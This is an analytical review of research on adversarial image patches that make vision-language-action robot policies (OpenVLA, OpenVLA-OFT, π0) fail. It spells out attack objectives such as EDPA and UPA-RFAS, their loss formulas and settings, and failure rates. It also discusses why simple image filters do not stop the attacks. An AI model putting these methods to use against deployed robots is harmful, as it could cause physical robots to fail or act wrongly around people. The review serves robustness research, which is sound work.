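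The patch's fixed position and orientation also limit the simulated results. To avoid covering the objects, Wang and colleagues chose one location for the patch in each suite, and they did not rotate or skew it in the conference version's tests. The patch began 120 pixels from the left edge of the image on Spatial, close to the middle, and 5 to 30 pixels from the edge on the other three suites. The patches made from BridgeData V2 images did the most damage on Spatial, and their more central position there may be part of the reason.

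### A real arm and four image filters

For the physical tests, Wang and colleagues used a UR10e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots, with a single webcam fixed at shoulder height. The robot had to put a carrot or corn on a plate, put a carrot in a bowl, or turn a pot upright. Across 100 trials with a UADA patch in view, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time.

They counted only tasks that the policy could complete without the patch, so this figure is closer to a relative attack success rate than to a plain failure rate. However, a robot that completes a task once may fail the next time for ordinary reasons, so the patch may not have caused all of the 43%. With 100 trials, chance could also move the result by about 10 points in either direction.

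The effect is still large for a physical patch, whose appearance changes with lighting and camera angle. Wang and colleagues compare the result with the 85.9% failure rate on Spatial from a patch made with BridgeData V2 images. If they used the same patch on the UR10e, it was optimised on pictures of a different arm.

They also tested four simple filters that process each image before the policy receives it:

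- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, at quality settings from 50 down to 10.
- Bit-depth reduction, which cuts the number of shades per colour from 256 to between 64 and 8.
- Median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of a surrounding square 3 to 9 pixels wide.
- Gaussian noise, which adds a small random value to each pixel.

The patches got past most of these defences. This is unsurprising, since such filters are suited to faint disturbances spread over the whole image, and a patch about 50 pixels wide can contain shapes much larger than a 9-pixel blur will remove. The tests also used patches that had been optimised without the filters. An attacker who knew which filter the robot used could optimise a new patch with it in place, so even the better results are little evidence of protection against an adaptive attack.

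### Patches that looked like robot joints

Wang and colleagues saw in some of their patches a "striking resemblance to the structural joints of a robotic arm". None of the three objectives rewards a patch for looking like a robot. The optimisation changed the pixels only to make the policy's actions worse, or closer to the attacker's target. If the resemblance is real, it is therefore a clue to which parts of an image most affect the policy.

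They suggested that current VLA policies are "often limited to a single robotic system operating within restricted camera views". A policy trained only on images of one arm from one side could come to depend on how that arm looks. A patch with similar features might then affect the policy's actions much as the arm itself does.

As a remedy, they proposed training scenarios that "involve complex multi-robot interactions". This could mean recordings from many kinds of robot, which is the natural response to a policy that has learned only one, or scenes in which several robots appear together. The difference matters because a policy can train on thousands of recordings of different robots in which the only visible arm is the one being controlled. In a scene with two robots, it would have to distinguish the arm it controls from the other, and that skill seems closer to the one needed to ignore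 a picture of a joint.

Their other proposal, which doesn't depend on varied data, is to check whether the robot's joints appear in possible positions. The joints can reach only certain positions relative to one another, so a program could estimate where each one appears in the image and reject any that appears in an impossible place. Even a very realistic imitation would then fail if it appeared where the arm could not be.

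Wang and colleagues tested neither proposal. They did not train a policy on more robots, or compare policies that had seen different numbers of them. The resemblance is a judgement by eye, and people often see familiar shapes in irregular patterns. A firmer test would count how many patches look like joints to people who don't know where the pictures came from, and then check whether those patches do more damage than the others.

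Even a reliable resemblance would not show that narrow training data is the cause. OpenVLA receives no measurements of its joint positions, so it has to find its gripper in the image. Any policy in that situation must respond strongly to the appearance of an arm, however many robots it was trained on. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) bases its attack on this explanation.

### OpenVLA had already learned from several robots

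The base model was pretrained on 27 data sets, whose names alone include Jaco, UR5, Franka, Fanuc and Stretch robots, so it does not fit the description of a policy limited to a single robot. BridgeData V2 made up 13.3% of the pretraining mixture, the largest share of any data set.

The description fits the LIBERO versions much better, since each learned its final behaviour from one simulated arm and one fixed camera. The hypothesis could therefore still hold if the fine-tuning made them vulnerable, but the attacks on the base model are some evidence against this. UADA patches made on the base model caused average errors of 26.4% to 31.9% of the largest possible error, compared with 14.3% to 18.1% for those made on the Long version. Each figure probably describes the patch's effect on the policy used to make it. If so, the model with only broad pretraining was no harder to disturb than the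 one with narrow fine-tuning. But the comparison is only suggestive, because one set of patches was made from photographs of real scenes and the other from simulated images.

A defender of the hypothesis could also reply that OpenVLA's mixture was not varied enough. Xing and colleagues found that robot data sets hardly overlap visually, so a policy may learn to recognise each laboratory's setup and treat it separately, in which case it would still know only one robot in each setup. This reply is plausible, but it changes the proposal. Adding more robots would not be enough, because the recordings would also have to show different robots doing similar tasks in similar scenes.

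A more direct test was possible in 2024, because OpenVLA's developers had already trained their Bridge-only version. Making white-box patches for both models and testing them on the same Bridge tasks would show whether the wider training mixture also helped against attacks. The two models differ in the amount of data as well as its variety, but this comparison would still be much closer than one between OpenVLA and a policy with a different design.

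### From one real arm to a different simulated arm

The BridgeData V2 patches provide another check. *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes 60,096 trajectories from 24 environments, all recorded with the same model of low-cost arm, the WidowX 250. Most of the data came from seven toy kitchens. LIBERO simulates a different arm, the Panda, which has seven joints and a parallel gripper (*FRAM*, 2026).

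BridgeData V2 has little variety in robots but more in camera views. Its recording setup had one fixed camera over the robot's shoulder, two adjustable cameras and one on the wrist. Every 50 trajectories, the person collecting the data moved the adjustable cameras, swapped the objects and shifted the workspace relative to the robot. Some of this variety is missing from a policy's training data unless its developers include images from the adjustable cameras. Walke and colleagues used only the over-the-shoulder view in their own experiments.

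UADA patches made from pictures of a WidowX raised the average failure rate of policies fine-tuned only on a simulated Panda from 23.5% to 57%. This is hard to explain if a harmful patch works by imitating the one robot that its victim knows, because a WidowX patch should then do little to a Panda policy. The TMA patches did even more damage. When they held the first component at zero, the policies failed in 89.1% of attempts. Shrinking these patches from the standard 5% of the image to 3% still left a failure rate of 72.4%, while enlarging them to 10% raised it only to 93.6%.

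The results were uneven, though. The UADA patch made the Spatial policy fail 83% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, but made the Goal policy fail only 14%. On average, UADA patches made from BridgeData V2 images were much less effective than those made from LIBERO images, so the effect may depend partly on the particular arm or scene.

The patch may transfer because all four victims were fine-tuned from the same base model with LoRA, which left the original weights in place. A patch made on the base model could exploit a weakness that remains in all four. The arm in the images would then matter little, and the patch might work just as well on images with no arm.

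The other explanation is that the policy represents different robot arms in similar ways. A WidowX and a Panda differ in size and colour, but both are rigid segments connected by joints, with a gripper at the end. A pattern that activates the features for a joint on one could do so on the other. This would fit the arm-like appearance of some patches, but it would weaken the case for training on more robots. Training on many arms encourages a policy to develop a general representation of an arm, and a single patch that imitates a generic arm might then work against the policy whatever robot it controls.

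Both explanations could be partly right. The same patches raised the failure rate of LLaRA, a policy from another model family, by at most 6 to 15 points, depending on task difficulty, which gives some support to the shared base model explanation. Lu and colleagues likewise describe most earlier patches as overfitted to a single model. But the LLaRA tests also used a different simulator and different tasks, so the change of model may not account for the whole drop in the patches' effect.

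When Wang and colleagues switched to BridgeData V2 in the LIBERO tests, they changed both the policy that supplied the gradients and the images used to make the patch. Making one set of patches on the base model with LIBERO images, and another on the Long version with BridgeData V2 images, would separate the two effects. If the choice of policy made most of the difference, the shared base model would be the better explanation. If the images mattered more, the next step would be to remove the arm from them and see whether the patches became weaker.

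## The comparison of OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0

Wang and colleagues worked almost entirely with OpenVLA, so they could only guess whether a policy with different training would resist patches better. In October 2025, Xu and colleagues ran one patch attack on three policies. Average failure rates rose by 74.7 percentage points for OpenVLA, 62.0 for OpenVLA-OFT and 31.4 for π0. OpenVLA was never trained on wrist-camera images, OpenVLA-OFT was trained on them only in fine-tuning, and π0 was trained on them from the start. Failure rates therefore rose most for the policy with no training on these images and least for the one trained on them from the start. This pattern is the main evidence that varied training data protects a policy against patches.

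### An attack that needs only the encoders

Xu and colleagues' Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) distorts the features that the encoders produce, without computing any actions. For an image, the features are $N$ lists of numbers, $p_1$ to $p_N$, one for each cell of the grid. The language encoder turns the instruction into lists of the same length, $w_1$ to $w_M$, one for each word or part of a word. An attacker who has these encoders needs neither the language model's weights nor any knowledge of the robot, so the same method can be used on policies with different kinds of output.

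EDPA scores a patch in two ways, both using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The patch contrastive loss measures how far the features with the patch, $p'_i$, have moved from the clean ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau\right)}$$

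The fraction compares a cell's similarity to its own patched version with its similarities to all $N$ cells of the patched image. The constant $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss stays low while every cell resembles its own patched version more than it resembles the other patched cells. If a cell were equally similar to all 256 patched cells, its loss would be ln 256, or about 5.5. The loss would be higher if the cell resembled other patched cells more than its own.

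The image-instruction alignment loss measures how much the patch changes the match between the picture and the words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\right|$$

Suppose the cell that shows a bowl has a similarity of 0.3 with the word "bowl", and the patch lowers it to 0.1. That pair contributes 0.2 to the sum. An increase counts as much as a decrease, so a patch also scores by making an empty stretch of table look more like a bowl. (The first version of the paper prints these two formulas under each other's headings. The project page by Xu and colleagues describes the two aims in the right order.)

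The attacker maximises a weighted sum of the two:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}\right]$$

Xu and colleagues first rescaled both losses so that neither would dominate just because its values were larger. They then updated each patch 50,000 times, using 16 LIBERO images at a time. For the two policies with a wrist camera, they made a separate patch for each view and pasted both in at once, so the robot had no clean view.

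Neither loss includes an action, so the attack relies on distorted features leading to bad movements. To see how this happens in OpenVLA, Xu and colleagues placed a patch in the top-left corner of the image and mapped which parts of the image each word of the instruction drew on. Without a patch, the words drew mostly on the arm and the relevant objects. With an EDPA patch, they drew mostly on the corner, in both the first and the last layer of the language model. A noise patch in the same corner changed the maps only slightly.

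### Failure rates with a 50-pixel patch

Each figure below is a failure rate in per cent, averaged over three runs of 500 rollouts per suite.

| Policy | Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 14.1 | 12.0 | 26.9 | 48.1 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA | Random noise | 34.8 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 74.9 | 46.7 |
| OpenVLA | EDPA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
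| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Random noise | 8.1 | 15.9 | 5.1 | 28.1 | 14.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | EDPA | 39.7 | 52.3 | 80.8 | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| π0 | None | 3.5 | 2.3 | 12.0 | 40.8 | 14.7 |
| π0 | Random noise | 4.0 | 4.3 | 17.5 | 51.9 | 19.4 |
| π0 | EDPA | 29.8 | 39.5 | 44.3 | 70.7 | 46.1 |

OpenVLA did not complete a single task in 6,000 attempts. Xu and colleagues also reran two of Wang and colleagues' attacks, UADA and UPA, and each produced an average failure rate of 97.4%. Because OpenVLA failed almost every time, the results can't show which attack is stronger, or how much weaker a patch could be and still stop the robot.

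The noise patch did far more harm in Xu and colleagues' tests than in Wang and colleagues', where OpenVLA failed in 28.3% of rollouts. Wang and colleagues placed their patches where they hid nothing important, whereas Xu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may sometimes cover an object. Noise alone raised the failure rate by 21.4 percentage points for OpenVLA, 11.5 for OpenVLA-OFT and 4.8 for π0. The policies rank in the same order under EDPA, so some of π0's advantage may be an ordinary tolerance of clutter in the image.

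Comparing drops in percentage points makes π0 look more robust than it is, because it often fails on Long even without a patch. Relative attack success is a fairer measure because it divides the drop by the success rate without a patch. For π0, average success falls 31.4 points, from 85.35% to 53.9%, so relative attack success is 31.4/85.35, or 36.8%. The other figures are percentages calculated the same way.

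| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All four suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 38.8 | 51.3 | 80.2 | 85.7 | 63.8 |
| π0 | 27.3 | 38.1 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 36.8 |

The three models stay in the same order after the correction, and also if Long is left out (100%, 56.7% and 33.9%) or the noise patch is used as the starting point (100%, 58.9% and 33.1%). But π0's lead over OpenVLA-OFT is uneven, at 12 to 13 points on Spatial and Object and 35 to 44 points on Goal and Long. If the lead came only from a sturdier visual encoder, one might expect it to be more even, although some tasks probably tolerate distorted features better than others.

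The attack on π0 was probably not at full strength either. Xu and colleagues used the same setting of 0.8 for all three policies, but when they varied the weights of the two losses, π0's failure rate rose clearly as the patch contrastive loss gained weight. OpenVLA failed at every setting, and OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate changed little.

### The same attack in other hands

Three groups have since repeated EDPA. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, attacked both cameras of OpenVLA-OFT and measured failure rates of 77.8% on Goal and 90.0% on Long, both within 4 percentage points of Xu and colleagues' figures.

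The results for π0 vary much more. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) made EDPA patches from Spatial images and pasted them into the wrist view only. A patch 32 pixels wide did not work, but one 64 pixels wide made π0 fail 25.3% of the tasks it normally solves. The standard deviation across three runs was 13 to 21 points, depending on the suite, so the score of any one patch depends a good deal on chance.

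Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, also made their patches from Spatial images only. Success fell from 68% to almost zero for OpenVLA, but only from 92% to 81.5% for π0, a relative loss of 11%. π0 lost nothing on Goal and Object. In a similar earlier test, Xu and colleagues found that a patch from Spatial images harmed π0 on the other suites nearly as much as patches made for those suites did. The results largely agree that EDPA hurts OpenVLA much more than π0, but they differ widely on how much it hurts π0.

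Tae and Lee also tested EDPA on π0.5, whose training data are even more varied, and it made the policy fail only 1.5% of tasks. This fits the diversity hypothesis, but a patch of random noise of the same size made the policy fail 6.5%, so EDPA did not find a useful pattern. Such patterns do exist, because Tae and Lee's own attack, which targets how these policies generate actions, makes both π0 and π0.5 fail almost every time. EDPA's low scores on the two policies therefore reflect the weakness of the attack at least as much as the robustness of the policies.

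### The wrist-camera explanation

Like Wang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues thought their patches looked something like robot arms. The likeness was stronger for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT than for π0. They proposed that the visual encoders overfit to the appearance of robot arms, so anything arm-like in the picture influences the features too much.

They give two reasons why OpenVLA's encoder overfitted to the look of a robot arm during pretraining. Robot data sets are tiny compared with collections of internet images, and most robot footage comes from third-person cameras, so an arm fills a large part of every picture. They argue that OpenVLA-OFT inherited this encoder and that wrist images came too late to undo the overfitting. π0 learned from wrist images throughout its pretraining, which they believe kept its encoder from depending so heavily on the arm's appearance.

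This hypothesis differs from Wang and colleagues' and implies that different training data would help. If the problem is that an arm fills every image, third-person footage of twenty more robots would help little, because an arm would fill those images too. Wrist-camera footage of the same robot might help more.

This explanation has problems, though. π0's training data included wrist images in addition to third-person images, which still showed arms. Wrist images also show part of the robot. The gripper always appears at the bottom centre, so Tae and Lee could cover it by putting their patch there in every wrist image. The wrist camera adds a moving background and close views of objects, but it isn't obvious that these would make an encoder less sensitive to arms.

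As a second explanation, Xu and colleagues suggest that policies with several cameras may be more robust because the extra views give them more information. That benefit would come from having a second camera while the robot works, whatever images the policy learned from. It would apply to both OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and would not be evidence that varied training data protects a policy.

The best evidence for the first half of the explanation, that patches work by disturbing how the policy sees its arm, comes from Wang, Xu and Li. They made UADA patches for OpenVLA under a constraint that penalised any change to the features of the cells where the real arm appeared. As they tightened the constraint, the patches did less harm, until they did only about as much as noise. However, constraining these features also limits what else a patch can do, so some of the reduction may be unrelated to the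 arm.

The second half of the claim, that π0 avoided this problem, looks weaker. When Wang, Xu and Li pasted an unoptimised picture of an additional robot arm into the scene, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to 4% and π0's fell from 92% to 45%. π0's loss was far larger than the one their EDPA patch had caused. π0 may depend less than OpenVLA on how an arm looks, but the added arm still roughly halved its success rate. The arm is a large object and may also have hidden parts of the scene. Repeating the test with a picture of something else of the same size would show how much of the loss comes from the arm's appearance.

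Other attacks suggest that the wrist camera can be a weak point. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that an adversarial object lowered the success of π0 and RDT by 16% to 21% when it was visible only to the wrist cameras, and by 12% to 15% when it was visible only to the top camera. *RefCloth* (2026) optimised the pattern of a whole tablecloth using OpenVLA-OFT. The cloth lowered π0's success by 62.5 points more than a cloth without an optimised pattern, and it did over twice as much harm through the wrist view alone as through the main view alone. A tablecloth covers much more of the picture than a patch, so this result can't be used to estimate the effect of EDPA. But pretraining on wrist images evidently does not make a policy safe from attacks in that view.

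### What else differs between the three policies

The three models differ in many ways, and Xu and colleagues knew that their comparison was not controlled. They write that the "differences between OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, and π0 extend beyond camera settings".

| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist images | None | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Action output | One action at a time, as tokens | Chunks of eight, predicted directly | Chunks, by flow matching |
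| Visual encoder | DINOv2 and SigLIP | DINOv2 and SigLIP | SigLIP |
| Robot data in pretraining | 970,000 trajectories | Same as OpenVLA | Over 10,000 hours |
| Joint positions as input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on LIBERO | Separately for each suite | Separately for each suite | Jointly on all four |
| Failures on Long without a patch | 48.1% | 4.9% | 40.8% |

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share their pretraining, but their relative losses differ by 36 points, compared with 27 points between OpenVLA-OFT and π0. The changes made in fine-tuning, of which the wrist camera was only one, therefore matter at least as much as all the differences between OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

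OpenVLA may be more vulnerable than the other two policies because it doesn't receive joint positions, rather than because it lacks a wrist camera. A patch that resembles an arm can mislead OpenVLA about where its gripper is. The other two policies also get this information from sensors in the joints, whose readings a patch cannot alter.

Action chunks could matter too. Kim and colleagues found that predicting actions in parallel and in chunks raised OpenVLA's success rate on Long from 53.7% to 86.5% without any new input. A more competent policy may tolerate larger errors before it drops an object.

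The visual encoder is the difference between OpenVLA-OFT and π0 that most complicates the comparison, because it is the part that EDPA attacks. OpenVLA's encoder joins the features of two networks, while π0's uses one, so the same change in cosine similarity does not necessarily have the same effect on both policies. EDPA might change π0's features greatly in directions that don't affect its action output, which would look like robustness.

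The models' training data differs in amount as well as variety. It also isn't clear that π0, with seven robot configurations plus open data, was trained on more kinds of robot than OpenVLA was. If anything in π0's data explains the result, camera views or the amount of data are more likely explanations than the number of robots.

### Which π0?

π0's 40.8% failure rate on Long without a patch is odd. Kim and colleagues list a rate of 14.8% for π0, Tae and Lee measured 13%, and Wang, Xu and Li measured 15%. Xu and colleagues' figure is much closer to the 39.8% that Kim and colleagues list for π0-FAST. The other suites fit the same pattern. Failure rates without a patch, in per cent:

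| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "π0" in Xu and colleagues' tests | 3.5 | 2.3 | 12.0 | 40.8 |
| π0-FAST, as listed by Kim and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 39.8 |
| π0, as listed by Kim and colleagues | 3.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 14.8 |

Xu and colleagues may have tested π0-FAST. They do not name their checkpoint, but all four rates lie within about a point of π0-FAST's. If they did test π0-FAST, which outputs tokens, flow matching cannot explain its robustness, and the later results for π0 concern a different model. That might account for some of the disagreement between laboratories. It would also matter for the diversity hypothesis, because π0 and π0-FAST can behave very differently despite similar training data, as they did in Fei and colleagues' tests with a moved camera.

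The high failure rate also makes the result on Long harder to interpret. This version of π0 normally succeeds in only about 59% of attempts on Long, probably on the easier tasks. OpenVLA-OFT normally succeeds in 95%, including on harder tasks that a patch may disrupt more easily. The relative measure may therefore still overstate π0's robustness on this suite.

### Holding the model and the attack fixed

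A fair test would be to train the same model separately on several datasets that differ only in the robots, or only in the cameras, and then attack every version the same way. No study found so far does this.

The closest test of varied training data is a comparison by Lu and colleagues, which varies the tasks but keeps the arm and cameras the same. They compared OpenVLA-OFT policies trained separately on each of the four LIBERO suites with one trained jointly on all four. Every policy was shown a patch made on the version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO-Long. Both kinds of policy succeeded in 97% to 98% of rollouts without the patch, but with it the separate policies succeeded in 43.5% and the joint policy in 5.75%.

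So the joint policy, which had learned from more varied tasks and scenes, was much more vulnerable. The gap is too large to be chance, even with only 100 rollouts per suite. Lu and colleagues also tried six older attack objectives in the same setting, and the joint policy did worse against all of them, by 5 to 27 points.

The joint policy may have done worse because it was more like the surrogate. Both had been trained on the Long demonstrations, while three of the four separate policies had not. The results by suite support this. On Long, the two kinds of policy did about equally badly (6% success for the joint policy and 3% for the separate one), and the whole gap came from the other three suites. But Lu and colleagues also made a patch using BridgeData V2 images and the base version of OpenVLA, which had not been trained on Long. The joint policy still did worse, with 40.25% success against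 61.5% for the separate policies, so similarity to the surrogate is unlikely to be the full explanation.

These were transfer attacks, and a white-box attack might rank the policies differently. The result still matters for Xu and colleagues' comparison, because they fine-tuned π0 jointly and the OpenVLA-OFT policies separately. If joint fine-tuning has the same effect on π0, it put π0 at a disadvantage, and π0's lead must come from something else. The result also shows that more varied training data does not always make a policy safer, at least when the variety is in the tasks.

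Testing the wrist-camera explanation itself would require two pretraining runs with the same model and the same number of images. One would include wrist images, and the other would replace them with additional third-person images. Both policies would then be fine-tuned identically with a single third-person camera, so that neither had an extra view during operation, and each would be tested against patches made on its own encoder. A simpler test could use the existing versions of OpenVLA-OFT that Kim and colleagues trained with and without the wrist camera and joint positions. Attacking both versions with white-box patches would show how much those inputs help when the pretraining is the same.

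## Patches made on one policy and used on another

An attacker usually won't have the weights of somebody else's robot policy, but may have those of a similar public one. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues presented UPA-RFAS, an attack for this situation, at a leading computer vision conference. They made their patches on OpenVLA and used them on OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

### Related features in different policies

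A patch made on one policy can only work reliably on another if the two policies process images in related ways. Lu and colleagues gave two policies the same images and looked for a linear map that predicts one policy's features from the other's. The best map accounted for about 65% of the variation in the second policy's features (R² ≈ 0.65). They also searched for pairs of directions, one in each policy's feature space, along which the features rise and fall together. The best pairs had correlations close to 1, so the policies share some directions almost exactly.

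Lu and colleagues do not name the two policies. The result would be much less surprising if they were OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which started from the same encoder, than if one of them were π0.

If a linear map $A$ relates the features, a shift in the surrogate's features implies a shift in the victim's:

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change the patch causes in the surrogate's features, and $\Delta g$ is the change it causes in the victim's. $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which the map $A$ stretches any direction. The residual $\varepsilon$ limits how much the patch can change the part of the victim's features that the map does not explain.

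Suppose the patch moves the surrogate's features by 10, the smallest stretch is 0.5 and the residual is 2. The victim's features must move by at least 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If the smallest stretch is 0.1, the lower bound is −1, which doesn't guarantee that the victim's features move at all.

Lu and colleagues report neither $\sigma_{\min}$ nor $\varepsilon$, and the real guarantee is probably weak. An R² of 0.65 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, so the residual could be large. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest stretch among thousands of directions. For π0 it would be zero, because a linear map from OpenVLA's converted features, which have 4,096 numbers each, to π0's, which have 2,048, must send some directions to zero.

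A patch can still transfer well when the bound guarantees only a small shift. For example, if a map multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.1, a shift of 10 becomes 9 in the victim along the first direction and 1 along the second. The bound guarantees only the shift of 1, but an attacker who finds the shared directions gets the shift of 9.

### How UPA-RFAS makes a patch

The main part of the score measures how far the patch moves the surrogate's features. One term adds up the absolute changes, and a contrastive term, similar to the one in EDPA, rewards features that point in a different direction from the clean ones.

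Two other terms involve the instruction. The attention term selects the 30% of the instruction's words that draw most on the image and rewards the patch for capturing more of their attention than any other part of the scene. The meaning term pushes the patch's features toward common robot vocabulary, such as "pick up", "open" and "left", and away from the current instruction.

The optimisation alternates between two stages. In the first, the attacker's program keeps the patch fixed and makes invisible changes to each training image that weaken the patch's effect. No pixel value changes by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the second, the program keeps those changes and improves the patch until it works despite them. The attacker doesn't need the changes once the patch is finished.

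This procedure imitates a surrogate that has been trained to resist small disturbances. In research on image classifiers, attacks made on such models transfer better, apparently because the models rely on features that other models also use. Lu and colleagues judged that retraining a whole VLA policy this way would take too much computation.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time. They made the patches using the base OpenVLA and real images, and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT policies trained separately on each suite. A lower task success rate means a stronger attack.

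| Version of the attack | Victims' success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 61.5 |
| Without the weakening stage | 62.25 |
| Without the attention term | 62.5 |
| Without the meaning term | 63.5 |
| Without the absolute-change term | 64.0 |
| Without the contrastive term | 70.75 |
| Without either feature term | 85.75 |

Each rate comes from 400 rollouts, so differences of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. The feature terms clearly matter, but the results don't show that the weakening stage, the attention term or the meaning term helps.

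A further test casts doubt on the meaning term. The victim policies succeeded in 71.25% of attempts when the term's vocabulary contained only action words, and in 75% when it contained only direction words. Both versions of the attack were weaker than the one with no meaning term. Lu and colleagues conclude that the patch needs both kinds of word, but another possible explanation is that patches vary a good deal from one optimisation run to the next.

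Patch size had a much larger effect than any of these refinements. The victim policies' success rate fell from 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 20.75% with one covering 10%.

### From OpenVLA to its relatives and to π0

Lu and colleagues used simulated images to make one patch on the OpenVLA model fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, and real images from BridgeData V2 to make another on the base OpenVLA model. They tested both patches in simulation. These are the average success rates over the four suites, in per cent.

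| Victim | No patch | Patch from the Long version | Patch from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one version per suite | 76.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained jointly on all suites | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained separately on each suite | 97.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

The patches do less damage when the victim is less like the surrogate. π0 failed only 6.5% of the tasks it normally solves when shown the first patch, and 9.2% when shown the second. These losses are a little larger than chance would usually produce, but the π0 test had no noise patch for comparison. In Xu and colleagues' tests, noise alone raised π0's failure rate by almost 5 percentage points, so the optimised pattern may have contributed very little.

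A patch made on one policy can fail on another simply because the two policies differ, so these results don't show that π0's varied training data protected it. Tae and Lee used π0's own gradients to make a patch that covered only 2% of the wrist image, and π0 failed 99.8% of the tasks it normally solves. Patches made on π0 do much less harm to π0.5, even though the two models are closely related.

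### Why the policy with more varied tasks lost more

Lu and colleagues compared a jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT with separately trained policies, using seven attacks and two surrogates. The joint policy had learned four times as many tasks as each separate one, but it did worse on average in 13 of the 14 comparisons and was only one point ahead in the other.

The results for individual suites support the explanation that the joint policy was more similar to the surrogate. The table gives success rates, in per cent, with patches made on the Long version of OpenVLA. The numbers after the older attacks' names show which action components each attack targeted.

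| Attack | Long: joint policy | Long: separate policy | Other suites: joint policy | Other suites: separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-style, 1 | 31 | 3 | 50 | 81 |
| Classifier-style, 1–3 | 39 | 3 | 57 | 80 |
| UADA, 1 | 21 | 3 | 48 | 80 |
| UADA, 1–3 | 33 | 4 | 44 | 80 |
| TMA, 1 | 61 | 25 | 72 | 91 |
| TMA, 7 | 34 | 62 | 57 | 84 |
| UPA-RFAS | 6 | 3 | 6 | 57 |

On Long, the joint policy did better than the separate one against six of the seven attacks, but on the other three suites it did worse against all seven.

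Most of the patches disabled the policy trained only on Long, which had learned from the same demonstrations as the surrogate. The joint policy had learned from those demonstrations and others, so it was somewhat similar to the surrogate in every suite. When Lu and colleagues made the patches on the base OpenVLA instead, the Long-only policy was no longer unusually fragile and kept a success rate of 80% to 90% against the six older attacks.

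Shared demonstrations don't explain why the UPA-RFAS patch made on the base model also hurt the joint policy more. Perhaps joint training left the policy closer to the base model than separate training did. Measuring the linear map between the base model and each policy would test this.

The separate policies may also depend less on visual input. A policy trained on only ten tasks can do fairly well by repeating a learned movement, and a patch cannot corrupt information that the policy doesn't use. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction, which fits this explanation. If it is right, some narrowly trained policies resist patches because they are inflexible, so their resistance is a poor reason to train policies narrowly.

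With these other explanations available, the comparison isn't good evidence that variety in tasks makes a policy more vulnerable.

### A patch that does not look like an arm

Lu and colleagues thought the patches they made with UADA looked like a robot gripper. Wang and colleagues had also seen part of a robot in their UADA patches. Lu and colleagues saw no robot parts in their UPA-RFAS patches, which transferred better to other policies.

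They argue that arm-like patches exploit details of one robot or scene, while a patch optimised on features affects something more general. However, Xu and colleagues also optimised on features, and some of their patches looked like arms. *VLA-Hijack* achieves transfer by deliberately imitating the arm. A patch's resemblance to an arm is therefore a poor guide to whether it will transfer.

The result weakens but doesn't rule out the idea that policies have overfitted to the look of robot arms. The pattern might still activate the encoder's arm features even if people can't see an arm in it, but nobody has measured whether it does. If policies are also vulnerable to patterns unrelated to arms, training on more kinds of arm would remove only one of their weaknesses.

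### Patches from models that never controlled a robot

In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that existed before any robot training. They made patches on Prismatic-7B, the public vision-language model that OpenVLA and UniVLA are derived from. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.75% without a patch to 49% with random noise and 33.2% with the optimised patch. For UniVLA, the corresponding rates were 93.1%, 67.6% and 46%.

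Part of the weakness therefore comes from the original vision-language model rather than from training on too few robots. More varied robot training might still have removed that part.

The effect of a patch depended heavily on which components the two models shared. Patches made on LLaVA-1.5, which has the same language model as OpenVLA but a different visual encoder, reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 43.8%. Patches made on PaliGemma, which has a different language model and shares only part of OpenVLA's visual encoder, did no more harm than noise.

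π0.5 does descend from PaliGemma, but PaliGemma patches barely affected it either. It succeeded in 93.6% of attempts, compared with 94.6% for noise. Pang and colleagues suggest that training changed the original model's weights too much for the patches to carry over, and that flow matching smooths out the disturbance. They did not test the two explanations separately. The first would mean only that π0.5 has moved away from its ancestor.

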